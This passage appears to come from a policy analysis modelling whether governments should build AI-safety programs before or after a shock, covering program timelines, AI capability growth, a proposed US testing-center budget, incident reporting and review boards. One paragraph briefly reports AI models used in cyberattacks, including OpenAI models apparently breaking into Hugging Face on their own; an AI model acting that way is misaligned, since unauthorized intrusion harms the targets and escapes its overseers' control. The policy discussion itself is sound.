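For a program that takes three years to build, waiting for a shock lowers the chance of success by about 8 percentage points if every shock leads to funding and by about 29 points if one in five does. Preparation could help in two ways. Ready-made proposals might increase the share of shocks that lead to funding from one in five to two in five, which would raise the chance of success from 57 to 69 percent. Trained staff and tested methods might cut the building time from three years to one, which would raise the chance from 57 to 63 percent.

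The model assumes that both rates stay constant, and that shocks and catastrophes arrive independently. Neither assumption is likely to hold for AI. As systems become more capable, catastrophes may become more likely. If *c* started at 0.05 and rose by 0.05 every year, a three-year program that started now would have a 69 percent chance of being ready in time. A program that waited for a shock would have a 45 percent chance if every shock led to funding, and a 17 percent chance if one in five did.

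More capable AI would probably cause more shocks, which would make waiting look better, but people might get used to frequent incidents and stop reacting. A shock could also reduce the danger by making companies more careful, or increase it by starting a race. If failures jump from trivial to catastrophic, as Yudkowsky and Soares think possible, *a* could be close to zero.

The model is also biased toward early action because it ignores cost and learning. A program that starts now might prepare for the wrong danger, or for one that never appears, while a program designed after a shock could use what was learned from it. The model assumes that every finished program works. It is useful for comparing assumptions, but not for estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is.

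### How long programs take

Three years may be optimistic for a government program. In the earlier cases, useful results often took much longer, even when money arrived quickly.

| Shock | Result | Time after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Shoemaker-Levy 9 (1994) | NASA commits to a regular search | 4 years |
| | NASA finds 90 percent of the largest asteroids | About 16 years |
| Anthrax letters (2001) | First emergency money for biodefense | About 3 months |
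| | Ability to respond quickly to an attack still gets an F | Over 8 years |
| Chelyabinsk (2013) | NASA opens a planetary defense office | Almost 3 years |
| COVID-19 (2020) | Vaccines | Less than 1 year |
| ChatGPT's release (2022) | Britain opens its AI Safety Institute | About 1 year |

Some of these results were much harder to achieve than others, so averaging them would be misleading. The shocks also did not necessarily cause them. The COVID-19 vaccines, for example, arrived quickly partly because of earlier research.

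AI can change a lot in the time a government takes to respond. Egan and colleagues report that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete software tasks that take people about five minutes. Two and a half years later, GPT-5 could complete tasks that take people more than two hours. On average, the length of the tasks doubled about every six months. If a disaster happened in January, money from the first budget an agency could plan around it would arrive 21 months later. At that rate, AI would by then be able to complete tasks about ten times as long.

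AI hacking also advanced quickly in 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers still had to guide Claude through part of the work. Eight months later, Sysdig reported an attacker that apparently needed no guidance, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own. Federal agencies typically take two to three years to write a regulation, so a rule proposed after Anthropic's report would still have been a draft when Sysdig's appeared.

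Congress can move faster in an emergency. In March 2020, it passed the CARES Act, a COVID-19 relief law, in just over a week. But sending money to households is much easier than hiring scarce experts or inventing tests for new dangers. Winter and Bullock argue that this kind of expertise and testing ability takes years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably start too late.

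### What advocates want to have ready

The most detailed proposal is for the US testing center. Egan and colleagues suggest a budget of $59.2 million a year, about six times what Congress has provided and twice what the White House requested for FY2027. It would pay for:

- 100 employees, including ten experts each in cybersecurity and biology ($34.2 million)
- contracts, grants, events and travel ($20 million)
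- computing power ($5 million)

They assume an average salary of $190,000, close to the federal maximum in 2025, plus 80 percent for benefits and overhead. That salary is still slightly below the bottom of the range OpenAI was offering, so the center might have trouble filling its positions even with the full budget.

Representative Obernolte said in June 2026, seven months after this estimate, that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. In July, CNAS reported that it and two other think tanks had recommended between $59 million and $100 million a year. Legislators may have wanted a more independent estimate, like the National Research Council's for the asteroid search. Ordering a similar study of AI testing would be a cheap way to prepare for the next shock.

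Advocates also want the government to hear about incidents sooner. On June 25, 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require companies to report serious AI risks and incidents. CNAS wants reporting to cover models that companies use only internally, which were about two months ahead of public models in early 2026.

Reporting should take fairly little work. Winter and Bullock say that a rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies each to send one email every few months. That description understates the work somewhat, because a company has to investigate an incident before it can describe it, and the government needs staff who can understand the report. Winter and Bullock also support a bill to protect employees who warn the government about serious dangers, even if their company has broken no law. Senator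 Chuck Grassley and Obernolte introduced it in May 2025.

The US government had a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate incidents, but its members worked part-time and could not force companies to hand over information. The board completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Egan and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, with full-time members and the power to demand evidence. This could make incidents harder to explain away, because there would be an official account while the public was still interested.

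They also want agencies to write plans for particular emergencies, listing the legal powers officials could use, and to practice them with AI companies. The plans would need regular updates. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan went eight years without a substantial revision, and a plan for AI would be out of date much sooner.

Winter and Bullock also propose a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They do not propose larger emergency powers, because a government could abuse them. They give no total cost, but argue that governments should spend almost without limit on this kind of preparation, because if AI might transform the world, even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the money. This argument supports nearly any proposal that might help, so it is little use for choosing among them. Experts and legislators' time are also scarce, and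 more money cannot quickly increase the supply of either.

The center is the only one of these proposals with an itemized budget. At $59.2 million a year, it would cost $592 million over ten years before inflation, about as much as Congress has provided or proposed for the NEO Surveyor asteroid telescope in FY2026 and FY2027 alone. The center would give the government expertise and earlier warning, but not a reliable way to control very capable AI. CNAS describes reliable control as an unsolved scientific problem, and neither CNAS nor Winter and Bullock estimate what solving it would cost.
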